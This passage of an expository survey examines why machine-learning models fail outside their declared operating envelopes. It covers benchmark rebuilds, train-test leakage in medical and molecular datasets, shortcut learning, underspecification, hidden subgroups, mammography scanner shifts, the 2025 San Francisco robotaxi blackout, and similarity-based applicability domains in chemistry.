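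Several causes could contribute to the remaining 3.6 points, and nobody has separated their effects. Some workers tick more readily than others, which the correction doesn't account for. Workers' standards may have shifted in the years between the two collections, and the original photographs have now passed two rounds of judgement while the new ones have passed one. Adaptive overfitting may also contribute. The correction lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. This weakens the evidence that later models gain more on new photographs than on old ones, but there is still no sign that their gains on the old test set failed to carry over to the new one.

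### What "photographs of these 1,000 classes" promises

From a declared envelope of "photographs of these 1,000 classes", a reader could infer very little about the accuracy of one of these classifiers. Recht and colleagues report that accuracy differs by 14 points across three test sets that fit the description equally well, and that it falls by 11 or 12 points even on a set built carefully to reproduce the original. Accuracy also depends on details of how people picked the photographs, which the description leaves out.

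Engstrom and colleagues' account is more favorable to defining an envelope by a list of properties. They attribute most of the drop to one measurable property, selection frequency, and find that once the two test sets match on it, a classifier's accuracy on one is within about 4 points of its accuracy on the other. That suggests adding selection frequency to the envelope.

An envelope based on selection frequency would be hard to apply in practice, because an operator can't know the selection frequency of an incoming photograph without showing it to dozens of people, who would then have identified the object themselves. The number also depends on who does the rating. The original ImageNet photographs averaged 0.71 in one study and 0.85 in the other, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to changes such as paying workers more and screening them. An envelope that required a selection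 frequency of at least 0.7 would therefore cover different photographs under the two procedures.

The three test sets in these two studies contain only photographs in which people recognised the object fairly easily. Users don't filter their photographs this way, and might photograph a half-hidden kettle. The classifier's accuracy would therefore probably be lower on unfiltered photographs of the same classes than on any of the three sets.

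### Other tasks and newer models

Rebuilding a benchmark is laborious, and few people have done it. Engstrom and colleagues cite a rebuild of MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, and summarise the replications up to 2020 as finding drops in accuracy from changes in the data but no adaptive overfitting. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports flaws in the tasks of a benchmark where AI agents reproduce the results of published research. The flaws surfaced only once agents were getting nearly everything right, and part of the response was to write ten new tasks using the original construction process.

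*HARENA* (2026) tests for adaptivity in models that recognise human activity from motion sensors, by running published architectures on 29 datasets. Relative to their rivals, the architectures did no better on the datasets in their original papers than on the others, and the same group of architectures led on the 14 datasets that none of those papers had used. The comparison is observational, and developers may have tuned on datasets they never reported.

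Test sets may survive so much reuse because designers can overfit a test set only through what they have learned from it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts a 2021 proposal by Arora and Zhang to ask how much information it would take to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If a short description is enough, the model has little room for quirks of particular test images.

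The lines fitted in 2019 no longer reliably predict how newer models will score on the rebuilt sets. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% on the original CIFAR-10 for its largest model. From that score, the straight line predicts 95.6% on CIFAR-10.1, while the difficulty model with its shift of 0.45 predicts 98.6%. The straight line's predicted error rate is about three times as high, although both models fit the 2019 data reasonably well.

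High scores on the rebuilt sets are also harder to interpret now, because recent image models may have trained on some of the photographs in ImageNetV2. These models learn from very large collections of web images, and ImageNetV2 consists of Flickr photographs that anyone has been able to download since 2019.

### Test images with relatives in the training data

A benchmark score can also be too high because some test images closely resemble training images. Recht and colleagues judged about 800 of the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test images to be near-copies of training images, and most models get 99% to 100% of those right. The effect on the overall score is small. If a model scores 93% overall and 100% on the 8% that are near-copies, its accuracy x on the rest satisfies 0.93 = 0.92x + 0.08, so x is 92.4%.

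Medical images can be much worse, because laboratories often cut many small pictures out of one large one. Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, studied benchmarks for classifying cervical cells under the microscope. Each picture in these datasets shows one cell, and cells from the same slide share its stain, lighting and focus. Researchers usually assign the pictures to training and test sets at random, one cell at a time. A test cell then avoids having a relative in the training set only if all its relatives also landed in the test set. If the test set takes a share q of the pictures and a slide supplied k of them, the chance that a test cell has a relative in training is

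1 − q^(k−1)

If a fifth of the pictures are put in the test set at random and each slide has four cells, a test cell has a 99.2% chance of sharing a slide with at least one training cell. One of the datasets, CRIC, has 11,534 cells from 400 slides, about 29 per slide, and 99.97% of its test cells shared a slide with a training cell.

Ghosh and colleagues then retrained the same models with each slide assigned entirely to either the training set or the test set. On CRIC, average accuracy fell from 90.48% to 78.40%, more than doubling the error rate. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that rare classes count equally, fell from 78.53% to 58.89%. On SIPaKMeD, another dataset with about four cells from each microscope view, accuracy fell only from 97.14% to 96.18%.

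A drop like this doesn't prove that the shared slides caused it, since splitting by slide also leaves fewer different slides to learn from. Ghosh and colleagues separated the two effects on SIPaKMeD by keeping the number of cells and microscope views in the training set constant and changing only whether it included relatives of the test cells. Including them added 1.73 points, while adding 43% more views without relatives gave no improvement. They did not run this experiment on CRIC, so the 12-point drop there may have other causes as well.

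An envelope for the CRIC models could say "single cells from conventional Pap smears", and both 90.48% and 78.40% would be genuine test results within it. A laboratory would get accuracy closer to 78.40%, since its slides won't be in the training data, and differences between hospitals and scanners could lower accuracy further. Even 78.40% may be too high, because the datasets don't identify patients and slides from the same woman could be in both the training and test sets.

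Other audits from 2026 found effects of similar size, though not everywhere. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) covers datasets of malicious programs converted into images for classification. In four datasets with many near-copies between the training and test sets, accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points after the auditors removed the copies. In two with few or none, it did not measurably fall. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a model answering questions about pathology slides scored 3 to 8 points higher on cases that were in its training data than on cases that were not, though the familiar cases may also have been easier. The problem also occurs outside image datasets. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) summarises earlier work on question answering,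 which found that most test questions in popular datasets had their answer or a close paraphrase in the training set, and that models did much worse on the rest.

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, expected the same in a popular collection of brain scans and didn't find it. Of its 1,600 test images, 28.8% had a near-copy in the training set. Removing them left the scores of nine architectures almost unchanged, and on average balanced accuracy even rose by 0.9 points. (They also cite Recht and colleagues as evidence of adaptive overfitting, the explanation that Recht and colleagues argued against.)

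The steady score does not show that the benchmark is sound, because the remaining test images are not independent of the training data either. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 of the test images to their patients, and for 95.5% of those, the training set contained another image of the same patient. The collection also merges several sources, and all the tumour-free scans came from a different source than most of the tumours. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, separated scans with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 96.7% for a ResNet-50 that used the scans themselves.

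## Which unlisted factors decide whether a model works?

A classifier that separates tumours from healthy brains by image dimensions and file size relies on information that no envelope for brain scans would list. Such factors can decide a model's accuracy in several ways. A model can learn a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. Training can leave the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to chance. A single label can also cover unlabelled subgroups, some much harder to recognise than others.

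### Cues that stand in for the right answer

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. One example is a small network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when position no longer predicted shape.

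At least three rules fit the training images of stars and moons. One uses shape, another uses position, and a third counts white pixels, because the moons were smaller. An ordinary test set is a random share of the same collection, so all three rules score well on it and you can't tell from the score which one the network learned. Someone writing an envelope for this network would probably put "drawings of stars and moons". That envelope covers eight combinations of two shapes and four corners, and the position rule is right in only four of them. Adding position to the envelope would make it match the competence region exactly, but nobody would think to add it without already suspecting the shortcut.

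A model learns a shortcut only when the data contain a cue and the training method favours it. Standard training rewards any feature that separates the classes, whether or not it defines them. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. They also argue that more data doesn't remove the cues, because cows stand mostly on grass in large collections too. Architecture can help. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons.

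*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) examines pneumonia detectors trained on chest X-rays pooled from different hospital systems. The X-rays often showed a small metal token marking the patient's left or right side, and its appearance varied by hospital, which made the hospital easy to identify. Pneumonia was also much more common in one system's X-rays than in the other's. A model that ignored the images and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

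If a model gives every X-ray from the same hospital the same score, and there are two hospitals, its AUC is

AUC = ½ + (a − b) / 2

An AUC of 0.861 means that the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from the hospital with more pneumonia is about 72 percentage points higher than the share of pneumonia-free X-rays that come from there. A model could reach this AUC by recognising the hospital, but the figure doesn't measure how much the networks relied on doing so. According to Geirhos and colleagues, such a network identified hospital systems almost perfectly and did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals.

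Limiting the envelope to one hospital wouldn't necessarily help. According to the 2018 study, scanners within a hospital may serve different patients, such as intensive care patients and outpatients, so a model could learn to recognize the scanner instead of the disease.

Early COVID-19 detectors were vulnerable to the same problem. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) uses 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 X-rays, taken before COVID-19 emerged, of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. A model could tell the groups apart by any change in equipment or practice between the two periods. The study cites DeGrave and colleagues, who found that networks classified most images using regions outside the lungs. For CT scans, *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy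 fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. It warns that confounding is very likely when the positive and negative scans come from different sources, especially if accuracy on the original data looks too good.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or ate refried beans. The predictions were surprisingly accurate for tasks that should have been nearly impossible. One model also learned to predict the year an X-ray was taken, according to Healthcare in Europe. Part of the signal may come from the patients themselves, since a knee can reveal something about age and weight, which are related to diet. But the models also used differences in X-ray equipment and markers that identify the clinic, as InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports. Attempts to remove these cues were only marginally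 successful, because the models learned other hidden patterns instead.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different places, so shortcuts in the data are not the whole explanation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

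A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that every training case has two measurements, u and v, which are always equal, and that the right answer is u. Any rule of the form

prediction = w·u + (1 − w)·v

is then perfect on the training data and on any test set from the same source, whatever the value of w. At a new hospital, a different instrument makes v larger than u by an amount d. The error is now (1 − w)·d, which is zero if w is 1 and d if w is 0. Nothing in the training data favoured one value over the other, so w depends on incidental choices such as the random numbers at the start of training.

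D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random starting values. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy varied much less for some other kinds of damage, such as added brightness, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points. A larger classifier that had first trained on a far bigger collection was more accurate throughout, but the accuracy of its retrained versions also varied on damaged images.

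Accuracy on the ordinary test set was at best a weak guide to which of the 50 networks would cope with the damage, because their scores were nearly tied. On the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a model's old score did predict its new one along a straight line, but those comparisons included models whose scores differed by tens of points.

On average, two of the networks also disagreed on 16.0% of the ordinary ImageNet test photographs and on 50.9% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in more varied settings. Two models with the same average score can therefore have noticeably different model scopes, even inside an envelope that describes the training data well.

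D'Amour and colleagues ran a medical version of the experiment on a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They repeated the last stage of training, on the medical images, ten times, changing only the random starting values, and kept one of five camera types out of the training data. The models' AUCs varied more on the 287 photographs from the unseen camera than on the 3,712 in the standard test set. Smaller sets give noisier scores, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had similar calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, on the four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the fifth. The experiment does not show that any of the models would be unsafe in a clinic.

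Evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Accuracy on one group of skin tones varied more across ten retrained models than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues tested four groups and call the results exploratory.

Chance can even affect which shortcut a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained models to score how similar two sentences are, then checked whether they rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many professions and compared the results with the share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models with nearly the same test scores.

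An envelope could list all five camera types, and a hospital could test its model on each, but the results would hold only until the model was next retrained.

### Subgroups behind a single label

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden stratification, a problem that can arise even when a model has learned the right features. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and have different consequences for the patient. If some are rare or subtle, a model can miss many of those and still have an excellent overall score.

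Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a network that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test set, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which are in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist marked as subtle. These figures imply that about seven of its roughly twelve misses were cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the cases. The numbers are small, with about four misses among the subtle fractures, but the researchers found the differences from the overall rate statistically significant.

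A model can also rely on a shortcut that is present in only one subgroup. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a tube called a chest drain. In a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, a network trained to detect pneumothorax had an AUC of 0.87. Its AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain. The network therefore worked best on patients whom doctors had already treated, although an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. A declared envelope of "frontal chest X-rays of adults" would include both groups without distinguishing them.

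Hidden subgroups can be common. In a collection of limb and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", 43% of the abnormal cases showed degenerative joint disease, and the network's AUC for them was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. The original labels had missed many of these cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this weakness matters little to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or surprising.

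### What "scanner model" leaves out

The declared envelope of a medical imaging model often lists the machines it covers. Acquisition shift is a change in how a machine takes or processes images, rather than in the patients. Listing the machines would be an effective safeguard if their names captured most of this shift.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial breast-cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The detector scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and a threshold determines which ones it flags. Blum and colleagues first chose the best single threshold for all the machines (23), then the best one for each machine (37 for Siemens, 16 for Philips and 30 for GE). In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged and specificity is the share of cancer-free mammograms left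 unflagged.

| Machine | Cancers | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Specificity, shared threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Specificity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Inspiration | 74 | 90.5% | 76.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Philips L50 | 35 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 77.1% | 92.0% |
| GE Pristina | 21 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 83.1% |

The detector missed about a third of the cancers on the Philips machine at the shared threshold. Lowering the threshold recovered only four of the twelve missed cancers. Radiologists reading images from the same machine had found 94.3% of the cancers, so the images contained enough information to detect most of them. An executive of the detector's maker told Blum and colleagues that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which makes the Philips result fairly predictable.

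Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure performance, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones. Each site also used one machine at a time, so the effect of the machine is hard to separate from other differences between sites. But scores on the Philips machine were still about ten points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and other patient characteristics.

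Machines of the same make and model can produce images that look different. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected settings from 498 machines in the UK, covering seven models. Machines of each model ran between two and seven versions of the workstation software and used at least three different image-processing settings. The 43 Siemens Inspiration machines had six software versions and ten processing settings. One centre used a processing setup named after itself, which no other Siemens machine in the audit had. Siemens machines also used between 80% and 150% of the standard radiation dose.

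The audit didn't run any detector, so it can't show which of these differences matter. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a study of screening images in which one of them did. After an upgrade to the image-processing software, an AI recalled about four times as many women for further examination, although people could hardly see the change in the images' sharpness. Recalls returned to normal after the AI's threshold was adjusted.

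A shift is much less serious if a new threshold can fix it than if the detector remains poor, as it did on the Philips machine. When only the threshold is wrong, the detector can still rank suspicious images above the others, and a small local sample may be enough to correct the threshold. But staff have to notice the shift first. A sudden fourfold rise in recalls is easy to see, though because cancers are rare, a fall in their scores could go unnoticed for months.

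Extensive testing beforehand doesn't rule out such shifts. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The system found 54.1% of cancers, counting those diagnosed up to 39 months later, against 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers then ran it on live cases at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, they found that the data had shifted and had to reset the threshold.

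### A power cut inside the declared area

Waymo's declared envelope covers all types of road, all hours and almost all weather within a mapped area. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Robotaxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a robotaxi was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

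Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and says that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm what it should do. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of city records that Fast Company reviewed, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand.

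If the fleet sends λ requests for help a minute and each takes h minutes to answer, Waymo needs at least λ × h people answering them. One broken traffic light barely changes λ, but a blackout raises it across the fleet at once. The missing condition was therefore how many lights were out and how many cars were asking for help at the same time, which an envelope that describes one car's surroundings can't include.

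It is debatable how much of this was a failure of the learned model. Waymo reported that most of the crossings succeeded, and the requests for help were part of the system's design. But the passengers and the fire crew depended on the whole system, which stopped working while every declared condition still held.

Other conditions later stopped robotaxis in the same city. In July 2026, robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused its service again after several cars could not get through storm-flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

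### Adding each factor to the list

A defender of declared envelopes can reply that every factor in these examples can be named. Once engineers know about chest drains or software versions, they can add them to the envelope, test each case and exclude the ones where the model fails. This reply fits some of the examples better than others.

| Factor | Could someone have named it beforehand? | How it came to light |
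|---|---|---|
| Subtle and cervical hip fractures | Yes, and a radiologist did | Separate scoring of each fracture type |
| Mammography machine rare in training | Yes, from a list of the training machines | Comparison of three machines |
| Hospital | Yes in general, though the metal token is less obvious | Poor scores at new hospitals |
| Chest drain | Yes, by a radiologist who thought of it | Review of the cases the network missed |
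| Image-processing upgrade | Yes, as one of many settings | A jump in recalls |
| Random starting values | Yes, but they aren't a condition of use | Repeated training |
| Many dark traffic lights at once | Single dark lights were in the plan | The power cut |
| Flooded streets | Yes | Cars got stuck |

Nearly everything on the list was describable, and specialists could have anticipated much of it. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, labelled the fracture types himself, and doing so exposed a real weakness. He and his colleagues found the chest-drain problem only by looking through the network's mistakes. They conclude that a list of subgroups is limited by what its writer understands, and that new treatments or diseases can make it out of date at any time. (Programs that search for weak subgroups automatically are the subject of a later section.)

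Naming a factor doesn't always deal with it. The Cyprus Mail article listed floods among the emergencies ten months before the cars got stuck in them. In the same article, Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should respond to the blackout by demanding proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. That would add earthquakes to the list before they caused a failure, but someone would still have to work out how to test for them. In the knee X-ray study, the researchers knew about the equipment and the clinic markers, but the models still had other cues after the researchers controlled for these.

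The reply is weakest for random starting values, because an operator can't avoid a bad set of them the way a driver avoids snow. The developer can train several models from different starting values and compare them on unfamiliar data, as D'Amour and colleagues did, but this only helps with the kinds of unfamiliar data that somebody thought to collect.

Longer lists also need more evidence. Suppose a detector's true sensitivity is 90% and a hospital wants to measure it to within about 10 percentage points. That takes roughly 35 cancers, or about 6,100 mammograms at the Swiss programme's rate of 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women. The UK audit included 36 combinations of machine model and software version, and testing each one separately would take about 220,000 mammograms. Adding image-processing settings and radiation doses would multiply that number. A national programme could collect that many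 mammograms, but finding the cancers that the first reading missed takes years of follow-up, and many of the machines would have newer software by then.

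## Does chemical class tell you where a molecular model can be trusted?

Chemists also face the problem of ever-longer lists, but unlike the makers of road envelopes, they have a routine way to compute how far a new input lies from the training examples. They have also long had a duty to state an envelope. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asks that models predicting a compound's activity from its structure have "a defined domain of applicability", according to *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models*.

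A molecular model starts from a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. A common approach turns this structure into a fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros in which each position records whether the molecule contains a certain small fragment. The model is trained on measured values, such as how strongly each compound blocks an enzyme, and learns to predict them from the fingerprints. Graph neural networks skip the fingerprint and pass information from atom to atom along the bonds. Both approaches depend on similar molecules usually having similar properties.

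### Ways to draw the boundary

The simplest envelope is a chemical class, such as small uncharged organic molecules. A narrower one is a set of scaffolds. A scaffold is a molecule's rings and the links between them, without the side chains, so aspirin and salicylic acid have the same scaffold, a benzene ring. Developers can also set ranges for descriptors, which are numbers such as molecular weight, or accept any compound similar enough to a training compound. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library, offers 11 ways to compute such a boundary.

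The usual measure of similarity is the Tanimoto coefficient. If one molecule has a of the fragments in a fingerprint, another has b, and they share c, then

Tanimoto similarity = c / (a + b − c)

A simple fingerprint could have four entries: a benzene ring, a carboxylic acid, an ester, and a hydroxyl group attached to the ring. Aspirin has the first three, and salicylic acid has all but the ester. They share two, so their similarity is 2 / (3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5. Adding a fifth entry for a methyl group, which only aspirin has, lowers the similarity to 2 / (4 + 3 − 2) = 0.4. Real fingerprints often have 1,024 or 2,048 entries, but the score still depends on which fragments they record.

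The cut-off is also a choice. *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR*, which predicts smells, uses 0.5, and *Machine learning-based prediction of SARS-CoV-2 bioactivity* uses 0.40. If salicylic acid were the only training compound, aspirin would be inside both envelopes with the four-entry fingerprint, but inside only the 0.40 envelope with the five-entry one. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) derives a cut-off of 0.2465 from its training data but selects candidates at 0.35, which it describes as a round value. It reports results at three cut-offs because membership depends strongly on the choice.

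### Near-identical molecules with different effects

Similarity is a poor guide for activity cliffs, which are pairs of molecules with similar structures but very different effects. *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* reports that changing a single atom can alter how strongly a compound binds to its target by a factor of ten, or even a thousand.

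If two molecules differ in potency, a model that gives them the same prediction must be wrong about at least one. Chemists measure potency in log units, where one unit is a factor of ten. If the potencies differ by one unit, the shared prediction misses at least one of them by half a unit or more, a factor of about 3.2.

van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, measured how much this matters in practice. They trained 24 methods to predict the potency of compounds against 30 drug targets. Two molecules formed a cliff if they were at least 90% similar by one of three measures (shared fragments, similar scaffolds, or similar text codes for the structure) and their potencies differed more than tenfold. The researchers split the data so that close relatives of the test compounds stayed in the training set, which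 puts the test compounds well inside any envelope based on similarity.

Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2023) retrained their models after a software bug mislabelled some of the activity cliffs, and their conclusions held (*Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”*). Depending on the target, 9% to 54% of the compounds belonged to at least one cliff. The method with the lowest error on cliffs, an older technique applied to fingerprints, had an average error 0.08 log units higher on cliff compounds than on the whole test set. For some other combinations of method and target, the gap reached 0.52 log units, a factor of 3.3.

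Comparing the error on cliff compounds with the error on the whole test set understates the gap, because the whole test set includes the cliff compounds. Suppose that 40% of compounds are on cliffs and that the root-mean-square error is 0.70 overall and 0.78 on the cliffs. The error on the remaining compounds is then 0.64, so the gap between the two groups is 0.14 rather than 0.08. Still, most predictions on cliffs were not far worse than the rest, and on most targets the methods that did well overall also did well on cliffs. Overall error was a less reliable guide to error on cliffs when the training set had fewer than about 1,000 molecules. On one such target, methods with similar overall errors had very different errors on cliffs.

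*When Molecular Similarity Works* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer neural networks on calculated electronic properties. Over 80% of the test molecules had a training neighbour with a similarity above 0.5, yet errors were at least 15% higher in the regions with the most severe cliffs. This is weaker evidence than the 2022 MoleculeACE benchmark, because the pairs of molecules that Hu and colleagues sorted by severity had an average similarity of only about 0.04 to 0.11, so many of them can't be near-identical.

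An envelope can't exclude activity cliffs, because a chemist can't know that a new compound is on one without measuring its potency, and after that the model's prediction is no longer needed.

### New scaffolds and distant clusters

Drug companies test their models on compounds they made after a certain date, since those resemble the compounds the models will be used on. Public datasets rarely include dates, so *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) recommends a scaffold split, in which no scaffold appears in both the training and test sets. It found that scaffold splits gave scores closer, on average, to those from date splits than random splits did.

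*Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Fooladi, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten ways of choosing unfamiliar compounds, using 14 kinds of model and eight datasets. Most of the datasets record whether a compound blocks a particular liver enzyme. The table shows how far AUC fell from familiar to unfamiliar compounds, as a range across the datasets. A negative number means the models did better on the unfamiliar compounds.

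| Unfamiliar compounds | Drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Random choice (for comparison) | 0.00 |
| New scaffolds | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| The heaviest fifth | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| The lightest fifth | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| The fifth that most prefer oil to water | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Distant clusters on a map of similarity | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| No training compound more than 0.4 similar | −0.08 to 0.23 |

An envelope limited to the training scaffolds would reject many compounds that these models handle almost as well as familiar ones. Fooladi and colleagues found only 1.93 molecules per scaffold on average, so a new scaffold often has a close relative in the training set. Two scaffolds may differ by a single atom, according to *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*. Some structures have no scaffold because they have no rings, including 26.3% of the repeating units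 in a polymer dataset in *Trust Beyond Accuracy*.

A fixed similarity cut-off guarantees little, as the last row of the table shows. With the same 0.4 cut-off, the average AUC fell from 0.88 inside the boundary to 0.66 outside it for predicting which compounds block hERG, a heart-cell channel. For predicting which compounds are active against HIV, it fell from 0.78 to 0.55, barely better than guessing. For the liver enzyme CYP1A2, it rose from 0.70 to 0.77. Part of that rise comes from an unusually hard set of familiar compounds, since the models scored 0.77 on familiar compounds when the split was random. But performance clearly did not collapse outside the boundary.

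Scaffolds matter more in some other studies. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a scaffold split raised a fingerprint model's error by 38% for solubility in water and by 83% for the energy of dissolving in water, but by only 4% for lipophilicity, the preference for oil over water. *A systematic study of key elements underlying molecular property prediction* found that most models did worse on new scaffolds in opioid-related data. Fooladi and colleagues warn that company datasets often contain long series of variants on one core, where a new scaffold would be a bigger change.

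A scaffold split can also be too easy a test. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) held out the most isolated and chemically remote scaffold groups. On these, one model that predicts whether a compound can enter the brain from the blood ranked compounds the wrong way round.

All of these tests define "unfamiliar" by structure, which a user can check beforehand. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the value of the property being predicted. It trained models on molecules with common values and tested them on molecules with rare ones, usually very high or very low. The best model's average error was three times as high on rare values as on common ones. Many models distinguished the unusual molecules from the rest but predicted values for them near the edge of the training range. For simpler properties such as density and heat capacity, some models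 were nearly as accurate on rare values as on common ones, but none did well on electron energies. Pretraining on large collections of molecules cut the error on common values by 12% to 35% but did not help with rare ones.

A user can't check a boundary set by the property's value, because the model is supposed to predict that value. A search for a record-breaking material is also meant to find compounds outside that boundary.

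### Leaving out an element

Crystals allow a direct test of chemical categories, because researchers can remove every material that contains a given element from the training data and measure how well a model predicts those materials. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, as part of more than 700 tests on three databases. Their models predicted formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements. The researchers scored each test by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

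On one database, a graph neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements it had never trained on, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so for 68%. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main failures. This pattern would be hard to describe in chemical terms in an envelope. Fluorine and chlorine are both halogens, but the graph network failed on fluorine compounds and scored above 0.96 on chlorine compounds. An envelope that excluded all nonmetals would give up good predictions for chlorine, bromine and sulphur. Li and colleagues tried several attributes of the elements, and none fully explained the pattern.

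The successes are easier to explain, because most of the models describe each element by properties such as its row and column in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. A missing element therefore often lies between elements in the training data. Li and colleagues checked this by mapping the materials as the trained models represent them internally (a later section covers this kind of distance). On the map, 92% of the materials with five or more elements lay within the region that the training data covered, although that data had only simpler materials. Earlier work had presented accurate predictions for the materials with five or more elements as a sign of powerful generalisation. Of the oxygen materials, 87% lay outside the region, with an R² near 0, while some of those inside scored above 0.9. The map depends on a threshold that Li and colleagues chose, and individual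 errors were only loosely related to it.

More training data did not always extend the region where a model worked. When the training set grew from ten thousand to a million hydrogen-free materials, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. The graph network consistently overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a 0.9 correlation with the true values, so a researcher who only needed to rank these compounds could still use it.

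### How well distance predicts error

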